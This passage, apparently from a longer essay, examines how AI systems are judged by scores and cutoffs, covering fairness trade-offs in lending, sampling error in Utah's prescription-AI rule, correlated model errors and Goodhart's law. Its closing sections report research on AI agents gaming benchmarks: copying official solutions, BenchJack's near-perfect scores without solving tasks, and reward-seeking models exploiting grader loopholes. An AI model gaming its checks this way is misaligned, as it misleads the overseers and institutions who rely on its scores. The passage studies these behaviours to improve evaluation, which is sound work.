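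Here is an invented lender with 1,000 applicants from each group:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 | 100 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 180 | 60 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 120 | 40 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False-negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 120 of 700, or 17.1% | 40 of 900, or 4.4% |

A good borrower in Group 1 is almost four times as likely to be refused as one in Group 2. The lender could equalise these rates with a different threshold for each group, but then the precision or the false-negative rates would differ. Leaving group membership out of the data doesn't solve the problem either, as *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) explains.

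So there is no neutral measure of fairness to put in a single score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing the measure according to the role. When a court detains people, for example, a false positive is a person held who would not have offended, so equal false-positive rates matter most. A test that only leads to a second look might instead need equal false-negative rates. In lending, the good borrower in Group 1 can still object to the false-positive rate even though precision is equal.

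The conflict is often smaller in practice than the theorems suggest. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) points out that practitioners rarely need rates to be exactly equal. If they allow a small margin, many models meet all three criteria even when the base rates differ moderately. In the lending example, if the default rates were 12 and 10 percent instead of 30 and 10, the false-positive rates would be 5.5 and 4.4 percent, a difference few people would object to. Better information also helps. With the original default rates, raising precision from 60 to 90 percent without missing more defaulters would lower the false-positive rates to 2.9 and 0.7 percent.

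The identity doesn't justify every gap between groups. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four open-source language models two financially identical versions of real mortgage applications, one for a home in a minority neighbourhood and one in a white neighbourhood. Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. Base rates can't justify that difference, because the applicants' finances were the same. The models' stated reasons for refusal also matched real lenders' reasons poorly, so a lender that checked only approval rates would have missed part of the problem.

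### Averages and minimums

An institution that has measured several kinds of error can average them or set a minimum for each. Suppose the hospital looks at three more systems, using the same 10,000 patients and the same costs:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20 | 980 | 2,980 |
| System D | 82% | 99% | 90.5% | 36 | 98 | 3,698 |
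| System E | 99% | 89% | 94% | 2 | 1,078 | 1,278 |

Averaging sensitivity and specificity would have revealed System B's poor performance, since its average is about 52 percent. But the average ranks D above C, although D misses 16 more emergencies and costs more. Requiring at least 90 percent on each measure would exclude D, and also E, which is by far the best of the three but falls one point short on specificity.

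Separate minimums have an advantage over an average when the errors harm different people. With an average, a lender can make up for wrongly refusing one group by doing better with another. A separate minimum gives each group some protection that the lender can't trade away.

A further problem with averaging fairness measures is that violations in opposite directions can cancel. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, studied risk scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They showed that a weighted sum of the violations of Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions always equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are distributed between the two outcomes. The sum has some appeal as a single number for unfairness, and the identity means that a more accurate score has less unfairness to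 distribute. But a modest total could conceal a large bias against one group's good borrowers and a large miscalibration the other way, and Elzayn and Goldin caution that they do not claim such offsets are ethically acceptable.

A checklist of minimums can't prove that a system is fair, either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another one. The violated criterion may not matter, though, and under some further assumptions, well-chosen criteria limit how large the remaining difference can be. A lender can still use minimums to rule out the kinds of unfairness it has thought of.

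### Why a single number might be right after all

The hospital still has to choose a system, and its choice implies how many false alarms it considers as bad as one miss. If it insists on both minimums, no single number fits its choices. It chooses C over D, accepting 882 more false alarms to avoid 16 misses, which makes sense only if a miss is at least as bad as 55 false alarms. But it also chooses C over E, accepting 18 more misses to avoid 98 false alarms, which makes sense only if a miss is no worse than about 5 false alarms.

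Decision theorists have a general argument against this kind of inconsistency. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over uncertain outcomes meet four conditions, the person ranks options as if by a single number. That number is expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The person must be able to compare any two options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. Mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome must not change which one they prefer. No outcome can be so bad that they would refuse even the tiniest chance of it, whatever they stood to gain.

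If the hospital's preferences are coherent in this sense, it should prefer the system with the highest expected utility when used in its own emergency department, which is a single number. Flores and colleagues take much the same approach when they recommend judging a classifier by the consequences of the decisions people make with it. The same measure applies to the nurse who does triage now, so the expected utility of carrying on as it is gives the hospital a natural cutoff.

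Expected utility can account for a limit on how many false alarms the hospital can handle. If its department can't cope with more than 1,000, the hospital has a good reason to reject System E, and it can represent this limit with a very large penalty for the 1,001st false alarm. Each system still gets one number, although the penalty per error is no longer fixed.

I think this argument defeats the general claim that one number can never represent different errors.

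It helps much less with a benchmark score, because the hospital needs a source for the weights, and the people affected may disagree about them.

### Disputed weights and fixed limits

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 72 patients and 50 healthcare professionals about a hypothetical improvement to a bowel-cancer scan. It would find one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened, but raise more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median professional would accept 1,250 extra false alarms for the extra cancer. The median patient would accept 4,250, the most offered, and 38 percent of patients would not give up the better detection at any rate offered.

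Participants had learned that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel, so 4,250 false alarms would mean eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found. Some patients may not have understood this. When the researchers explained the harms again, about a third of the participants who had refused to trade changed their minds. Professionals who suspect that patients have misjudged the numbers still can't simply substitute their own values, because the patients are the ones who will have either the cancer or the colonoscopy.

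In cancer care both errors fall on the same person, as *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes, but in lending they mostly fall on different people. Suppose a default costs the lender $10,000 and refusing a good borrower costs it $1,000 in lost profit. Under the formula, the lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 9 percent. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant $4,000, including that loss raises the threshold to 33 percent, though including the harm that a default does to the borrower would lower it again. Whether applicants with a 20 percent risk get a loan therefore depends on whose losses go into the calculation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't settle this, because it concerns one person's preferences and doesn't say how to combine those of lenders and applicants.

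Disagreement about weights doesn't always change the decision. System A does less harm than System B as long as a miss is worse than a false alarm, so the professionals and patients in Boone and colleagues' study would presumably all choose A. The choice between C and D changes when a miss counts as much as 55 false alarms, and reasonable people might well choose weights on either side of that. An institution can calculate the weight at which its decision would change and ask whether anyone affected would choose a weight on the other side. For criminal risk scores, Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. By the formula, a court could then label people high risk when their estimated risk is above 28 percent or above 6 percent, which would put very different numbers of people in the high-risk group.

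Some people also think that no benefit, however large, can justify certain harms. They might hold that a lender must not refuse an applicant because of race, however much money it would save, or that a court must not knowingly jail an innocent person, however many thefts that would prevent. Such views violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's last condition. A defender of expected utility can assign these wrongs a huge penalty, but enough small benefits will outweigh any finite penalty. An infinite penalty doesn't work either, because every real system has some chance of committing the wrong, so all of them would score equally badly.

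A more workable approach is to treat rights as limits and use expected utility to choose among the systems that respect them. In lending, legal duties may add further limits. Systems can still be compared by a single number, but a high number is no longer enough to qualify a system for the role.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on the weights and the limits, a hospital couldn't find its expected utility on a leaderboard, because expected utility depends on the hospital's own patients. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, tested six models on 50 written cases, half of them emergencies, and ran each case three times. In deciding who needed the emergency department, GPT-5.6 Sol made only false alarms, in 3 of 75 responses to non-emergencies, and Claude Opus 4.8 made only misses, in 5 of 75 responses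 to emergencies. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore slightly more accurate overall, at 98 percent to Claude's 96.7.

Now suppose that both models kept the same error rates with the 10,000 patients from the start of this section, of whom only 2 percent had an emergency:

| | Accuracy on the 50 cases | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy on 10,000 patients | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 0 | 392 | 96.1% | 392 |
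| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.7% | about 13 | 0 | 99.9% | about 1,330 |

Claude is now the more accurate model, although neither model has changed. GPT-5.6 Sol still has the lower weighted error when a miss has a weight of 100, but Claude's is lower if a miss counts as fewer than about 29 false alarms. The test recorded too few errors to show which model is better, and real patients may not resemble the written cases. Even so, a hospital could do this calculation with its own base rate and weights for any benchmark that reported misses and false alarms separately, but not for one that reported only accuracy.

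## How much a finite test can show

Premise 4 of the cutoff argument is that the test is large enough to show whether a system meets the required level. A test covers only a sample of cases, and another sample of the same size would usually give a slightly different score. This sampling error rarely changes the result for a system far above or below the cutoff, but it often determines whether a system near the cutoff passes.

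### Four disagreements in 250 cases

Utah's agreement with Legion, a company that uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions, sets a cutoff. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a doctor must review each of the first 250 requests, and the AI must agree with the doctor on more than 98 percent of them. Since 98 percent of 250 is 245, the AI must agree on at least 246 requests and can disagree on at most 4.

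A system with exactly 4 disagreements has an observed rate of 1.6 percent. Its true rate, over all the requests it might ever receive, could be higher. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing 4 or fewer disagreements is

Σ C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 4.

This chance falls as *p* rises, and it reaches 5 percent when *p* is about 3.6 percent, which is called the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound. So a system can pass even though its results are compatible with a true rate nearly twice the 2 percent that the rule seems to allow.

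A system with a true disagreement rate of 3 percent has about a 13 percent chance of passing. If it gets five independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about 50 percent (1 − 0.872⁵). Even if nobody cheats and five vendors each submit one system of this quality, the chance that at least one passes is the same.

Utah could demand stronger evidence from the same 250 cases by allowing only 1 disagreement. The upper bound on the disagreement rate of a system that just passed would then be about 1.9 percent. But a good system, with a true disagreement rate of 1 percent, would fail about 71 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent under the actual rule. With a fixed number of cases, a regulator can only reduce false passes by failing more good systems.

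These figures are valid only if the cases are independent and resemble the system's future work. If the 250 requests came from 50 patients who each renewed five times, they would contain less information than 250 requests from different people. A confidence bound also applies only to more cases of the same kind, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the system will do worse in its actual work than on the test.

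### Failures too rare to appear

If a reviewer sees no failures in *n* cases, the upper bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. This is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without complications. The rule works for more than about 30 cases. No failures in 250 cases gives an upper bound of 1.2 percent, and no failures in 1,250 gives 0.24 percent.

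Utah's rule adds a second stage of 1,000 requests, for a total of 1,250 reviewed cases. If a serious harm occurs once in 1,000 cases, the chance that it never appears in those 1,250 is 0.999¹²⁵⁰, or about 29 percent. If the system then handled 100,000 requests, about 100 patients would suffer that harm. A tester would need about 3,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it did appear once, it would count as a single disagreement, which the rule permits, so somebody would have to notice how serious it was.

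The bound is deliberately pessimistic, which can mislead people who compare systems. A hospital might test a triage system on 300 cases without a failure and get an upper bound of 1 percent, while its nurses have an observed failure rate of 0.5 percent. The hospital can't conclude from these figures that the nurses are safer, because the first is a worst case and the second is an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against this kind of comparison.

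Engineers faced a more extreme version of the rare-failure problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

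Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a period without failures. If the tester starts with no useful evidence about the failure rate, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for another *t* hours without failure, so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. Counting requests instead of hours, a system that had handled 1,250 without harm would have one chance in nine of handling another 10,000 without harm. Good evidence about how developers built the system can improve these odds, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it is rarely enough when the requirement is extreme.

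Most institutions don't need one-in-a-billion reliability, though. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgery fails fairly often. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A program that renews prescriptions is closer to this than to flight control, since a tester can run thousands of stored requests quickly. But checking whether each answer was right can be slow, as Butler and Finelli point out.

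### What an agreement rate leaves out

An agreement rate treats the reviewing doctor's decision as the right answer, so when the AI and the doctor make the same mistake, that mistake counts as a success.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. They use it for pairs of AI models, but the algebra is the same for an AI and a doctor. Of the renewals that someone should refuse, let *a* be the share that the AI approves, *b* the share that the doctor approves, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then

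share that both approve = *ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

If the AI wrongly approves 10 percent of these requests and the doctor 5 percent, both wrongly approve 0.5 percent when their errors are independent. If the AI also wrongly approves every request that the doctor does, both wrongly approve 5 percent. The harm is then ten times as great, although neither is less accurate and the two agree more often.

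The doctor's errors may also depend on the AI's answer. A busy reviewer who sees the AI's decision first may accept it. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5 percent of requests, and the reviewer notices only a third of the mistakes and raises no false objections. The two will agree on 98.3 percent of requests. The AI would pass Utah's first stage about 60 percent of the time, and it would pass every time if the reviewer noticed none of the mistakes.

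Easy cases can also raise the agreement rate. If 95 percent of requests are routine and the AI always matches the doctor on those, it needs to match the doctor on only 70 percent of the difficult ones to reach 98.5 percent overall. A sample of 250 would include about 12 difficult requests, too few for a reliable estimate of how often the AI matches the doctor in the cases where a second opinion is most useful.

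Still, an agreement rate can be good evidence. Most prescription renewals have no certified right answer, and if the state already trusts doctors to make these decisions, matching them is a reasonable target. The reviewers should decide each case before seeing the AI's answer. The state could also mix in requests with known problems to see how many the reviewers catch, and report agreement on difficult requests separately. These measures slow the review, but without them nobody can tell whether 98 percent agreement means that the system is good or that tired doctors missed its mistakes.

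### The same mistake in every copy

Suppose that 500 clinics each have their own doctor, and each doctor has a 1 percent chance of wrongly believing that two drugs are safe together. On average, five clinics would have a doctor who makes this mistake, and more than a dozen would be surprising. If all 500 clinics instead use one AI model with a 1 percent chance of the same flaw, most likely no clinic is affected, but there is a 1 percent chance that every clinic is. The expected number is five in both cases, but with separate doctors, a patient who gets a second opinion at another clinic will probably find a doctor who knows the drugs are unsafe together.

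However, once someone finds the single model's flaw, the developer can correct it at every clinic, whereas someone would have to find the five mistaken doctors one by one. Doctors' mistakes also aren't really independent, since many doctors learned from the same books.

Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, so using several of them may not protect an institution. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The problem seems no smaller in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026),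 the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

Adding more models therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures the loss with a standard formula, in which *k* voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent ones. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Human annotators were worth between 4 and 6 votes by the same measure. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree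 about, so some of the models' "errors" were defensible minority readings.

Models' errors were also more correlated than people's on forecasting questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among three models' errors, and cites earlier research that put the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often everything fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. That is 5.2 percent, more than twice what the correlations between pairs predicted, although with so few problems the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent. (When 67 models all miss a question, it is also worth checking the answer key.)

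Choosing a very different model as the second reader reduces the overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers but only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one. But the smaller models were less accurate, and Gorbett and colleagues' formula shows that a higher error rate can cancel the benefit of independence.

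Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that needs no answer key. They asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two." If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same error. A hospital could ask each model whether to renew a prescription and, separately, whether to refuse. But the check can't detect models that consistently give the same wrong answer, so passing it doesn't show that the models are right.

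### When every lender uses the same model

Economists and computer scientists call the use of one algorithm across a whole field algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can leave everyone worse off even when the shared algorithm is the most accurate one available. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other. Each firm can use its own algorithm or a more accurate shared one. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does. But the two hires are better on average if both firms use their own algorithms, because two separate algorithms contain more information about the candidates than one.

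The better-known worry is that a person whom the shared algorithm rejects has nowhere else to go. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this objection fails for hiring. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job however many algorithms the firms use. Sharing one algorithm changes which ten people miss out, and a single algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination.

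This reply works less well for loans, because the number of loans isn't fixed. If each lender approves everyone above some score, an applicant whom one model underrates gets no loan when every lender uses that model, but might get one from a lender that uses another. The drawback of using different models is that some people who will default also get more chances to borrow. Kim and colleagues simulated something similar with interviews. Twenty firms each chose a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, and about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked interviewees at random, only 0.3 percent would have missed out. Some of the 20 percent, though, were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible firm would reject.

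Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it fails to explore. If the shared algorithm underrates an option early on, nobody tries that option again or discovers the mistake. In their simulations, separate groups that did not share information identified the better of two options more often. Lending is especially prone to this problem, but if lenders used several models, some lender would probably lend to an underrated applicant, and its records would show that the others were wrong.

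Competition may limit the damage. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the common algorithm overlooks. Neither argument helps much if a regulator approves only one model and everyone has to use it.

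### What an update does to a score

A score applies to one version of a model with particular instructions, settings and tools. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on rules about eligibility and insurance cover. On one set of rules, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7 percent in March 2026 and 98.5 percent in April, under the same model name. An institution with a cutoff of 95 percent would have rejected it in March and accepted it a month later. Several other results also failed to replicate after six weeks with the same instructions. Whether the model behind the name had changed or its answers varied between runs, the earlier score did not reliably predict the performance a user would get.

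An update can raise the score and still introduce new dangers. If it corrects 20 old mistakes in 1,000 cases and adds 10 new ones, accuracy rises by one percentage point, but reviewers who knew the old system's weaknesses will be watching for the wrong mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. They also calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and there is no other evidence, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By that reasoning, if a vendor's last eight updates were all safe, the next one has a 90 percent chance of being safe.

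After each update, an institution can run the new version on the 1,250 cases that doctors have already reviewed and look for decisions that changed. If 15 changed, a doctor can reconsider just those 15. If none changed, the update probably changes no more than about 0.24 percent of decisions on similar cases, by the rule of three. The institution could also require the vendor to freeze the approved version, but that would also preserve its known faults. For rules as definite as filing deadlines, *Confidently Wrong* recommends an ordinary program, which gives the same answer every month.

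### What better evidence costs

A regulator that can afford more cases can reduce false passes and wrongful failures together. The table shows how often a system would pass if Utah kept its requirement of more than 98 percent agreement but reviewed four times as many cases:

| True disagreement rate | Passes with 250 cases | Passes with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 99.7% |
| 2% | 44% | 47% |
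| 3% | 13% | 2% |
| 4% | 3% | under 0.1% |

A system exactly at the cutoff has about an even chance of passing with either number of cases. Reviewing 1,000 cases at three minutes each would take a doctor 50 hours. That is a lot for one clinic, but if 500 clinics use the model and split the work, each needs to spend only six minutes. Because all copies of the model are alike, clinics can share the work of testing it well, but its mistakes also spread more widely.

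Utah's second stage requires more than 99 percent agreement on its 1,000 requests, so it allows at most 9 disagreements. A system whose true disagreement rate is 3 percent has less than one chance in 100,000 of passing. The two stages together are a much stronger test than the first alone. In the second stage, though, doctors review the decisions only afterwards, so some patients may get a prescription that a doctor would have refused.

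Reviewers who count disagreements as they arise can sometimes stop before checking every case. The 3 percent system would reach its tenth disagreement, and so fail the second stage, after about 330 requests on average. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a general method for stopping early, called sequential testing, in the 1940s. The tester decides in advance what results will end the test with a pass or a fail. To tell a 1 percent system from a 3 percent one with a 5 percent risk of error either way, a fixed test needs a little over 500 cases, while Wald's method needs between 200 and 300 on average. The limits have to be set in advance because a regulator that stopped as soon as the results looked good might pass any system with no disagreements in its first 50 cases, and that would happen with the 3 percent system more than a fifth of the time.

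Utah's rule requires monitoring to continue after approval through monthly random samples, but random samples are slow to reveal rare harms. Suppose a system handles 10,000 requests a month and reviewers check 100 of them. If one request in 1,000 harms a patient, reviewers would take about ten months on average to find the first case, and by then about 100 patients would have been harmed. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal the problem sooner, and reviewers can improve their chances by checking more of the cases where a mistake would be most dangerous.

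## What happens to a score once authority depends on it

A score becomes a gating metric when permission, money or a role depends on it, which gives people or systems a reason to raise it. A company that can't sell its system until the system passes, for example, has a strong reason to raise its score. The calculations for Utah's 98 percent rule don't account for this pressure, because they treat agreement as something that reviewers simply observe. Premise 5 of the cutoff argument is that the score keeps its meaning under that pressure.

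The best-known reason for doubt is Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts that in 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. People usually shorten this to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, which is too strong, because some scores remain quite good measures even as targets.

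### Four ways a score can come apart from the goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In its basic model, which is very close to a benchmark cutoff, a regulator can't observe the goal directly, so it accepts anything that reaches a threshold on a proxy.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score selects for true accuracy but also for anything else that raises the score, including luck. Suppose the triage systems on the market have a true accuracy of 85 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a test adds random error with a standard deviation of 3. If both are normally distributed, real differences account for 4²/(4² + 3²), or 64 percent, of the variance in scores. The best estimate for a system that scores 92 is then 85 + 0.64 × 7, or about 89.5 percent. A hospital that wants an expected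 accuracy of 90 would need to require a score of about 93. This is the easiest mechanism to correct for, as *Embedded Agency* points out, but the hospital has to know roughly how accurate the systems on the market are.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that under-report wind speeds beyond the range they were built for. On a benchmark where 5 percent of the official answers are wrong, a system can score above 95 percent only by reproducing some of the errors.

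Causal Goodhart occurs when raising the score does not advance the goal, even though the two usually go together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so length correlates with quality, but a developer who selects for length will get longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with a different goal. In a story that may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

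How much damage chasing a score does depends on how far the score can diverge from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the strong form depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. If a triage vendor's best trick adds one point, chasing the score mostly wastes the vendor's money, but if some trick earns full marks without any skill at triage, the highest scorers may be the worst systems.

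A cutoff also concentrates the pressure on vendors just below it. On a leaderboard, every extra point is worth something to every vendor, but with a cutoff of 90, a vendor at 89 can gain a whole market from one more point, while a vendor at 94 gains nothing.

### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Developers can raise a score without changing how they build their models by testing several versions and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) investigated this at Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Using data on 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models, the paper found that a few companies had been able to test many unnamed versions privately and choose which to make public. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models.

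To find out how much luck could affect a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the gap is noise, but a company allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

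Companies with more models on the site also collect more of its visitors' questions, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. This looks like causal Goodhart, since the training mostly made the model better at pleasing Arena visitors.

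Chatbot Arena's operators replied in 2025 that they had tried to honour every company's testing requests, and that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. They also objected that the researchers' simulations treated real differences between versions as luck. That objection is reasonable for versions that differ, since a company that picks the best of 27 may well release a better model, but it doesn't explain the identical copies. The researchers disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

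An institution can fix this by letting a vendor try as many versions as it likes in private, then testing the chosen one once on fresh cases and counting only that result. This keeps the benefit of any real improvement without the luck from earlier rounds.

### Practising for the test

Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on the kind of task a benchmark uses. If the benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions, they can train the model on many other multiple-choice questions without using any from the test, which breaks no rules. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They found that newer models scored higher than older ones trained with as much computing power, but this advantage largely disappeared after they gave all the models the same extra training on the relevant kind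 of task.

A hospital comparing two vendors' systems could therefore mistake more practice for more ability. A fixed cutoff also becomes easier to reach as vendors learn the format. If the vendors allow further training, the hospital could give every system the same practice before testing, as the researchers did. That would correct the comparison between systems, but it wouldn't tell the hospital what score is good enough for its patients.

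Contamination is more serious because information about the test itself reaches the model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes several routes. Training and test cases may come from the same source, a training case may be nearly identical to a test case, or a developer may query the same hidden test so often that the results reveal what is in it. Searching the training data for exact copies of test questions misses paraphrases.

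Some developers check carefully for overlap between their training data and the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared wording, near-duplicates and similar meaning. An institution buying a system usually can't repeat such a check, because it has no access to the training data.

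A system with internet access can also look up answers during the test. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reviews research in which agents that could search the web found the answers to about 3 percent of benchmark questions. The effect on the score depends on which questions those are. If a system with a true accuracy of 88 percent looks up a typical 3 percent, it gains less than half a point, because it would have got most of them right anyway. If it looks up only questions it would have got wrong, its score rises to 91 percent and passes a cutoff of 90.

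### Passing without doing the work

Agent benchmarks give a system a task to do on a computer, such as repairing a program, and then check the result automatically. A system can fool these checks by pursuing the measured score without doing the intended work, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

Wang, Li and colleagues built a tool called BenchJack to look for such weaknesses in ten popular agent benchmarks (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026). It found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. Major AI companies regularly report results on many of these benchmarks.

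BenchJack shows which scores are possible, whereas a cutoff is in trouble only if the systems that take the test actually do this. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked at what models had done. They used AI judges to read the records of 3,810 passing attempts, and counted a violation only where there was evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the test in a way that affected its grade. Their results for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, cover tasks that the compared models had all passed:

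| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most violations on this benchmark consisted of finding and copying the official solution. An institution that saw only the number of passes would not have known how many of them involved any programming skill.

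The low violation rates for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are encouraging, but these newer models may have had fewer chances to cheat, because the testers had not given every model the same access to the internet and to old versions of the code. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the low rates to better behavior. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, no model they report had a violation rate above 13 percent, which suggests that the rate depends as much on the test as on the model.

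Flawed checks can also mark correct work as wrong. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major flaws in 25.7 percent of them, including wrong official answers and instructions that left out something the checker required. When the researchers removed flawed tasks, average scores on two leading agent benchmarks rose by almost 10 percent. Human reviewers fully confirmed only 73 percent of a sample of the major flaws, so the true share is probably lower. The reported share was higher for medical benchmarks than for most others, at 41.5 percent of tasks. A hospital that required a score of 90 percent on such a test could reject a system because the test marked its correct answers wrong.

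### What training teaches a model to pursue

This can happen without developers intending it. Much of the training of current models is reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each output, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The grader's score works like a gating metric during training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in environments with loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to.

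A model might do this out of habit or because it has worked out what its grader would reward and is acting accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls the second case "reward-seeking". A reward-seeking model can still behave well. It might notice that it could fake a test result, conclude that the grader would probably catch it, and do the work properly. This is a problem for an institution because the good behaviour depends on the grader.

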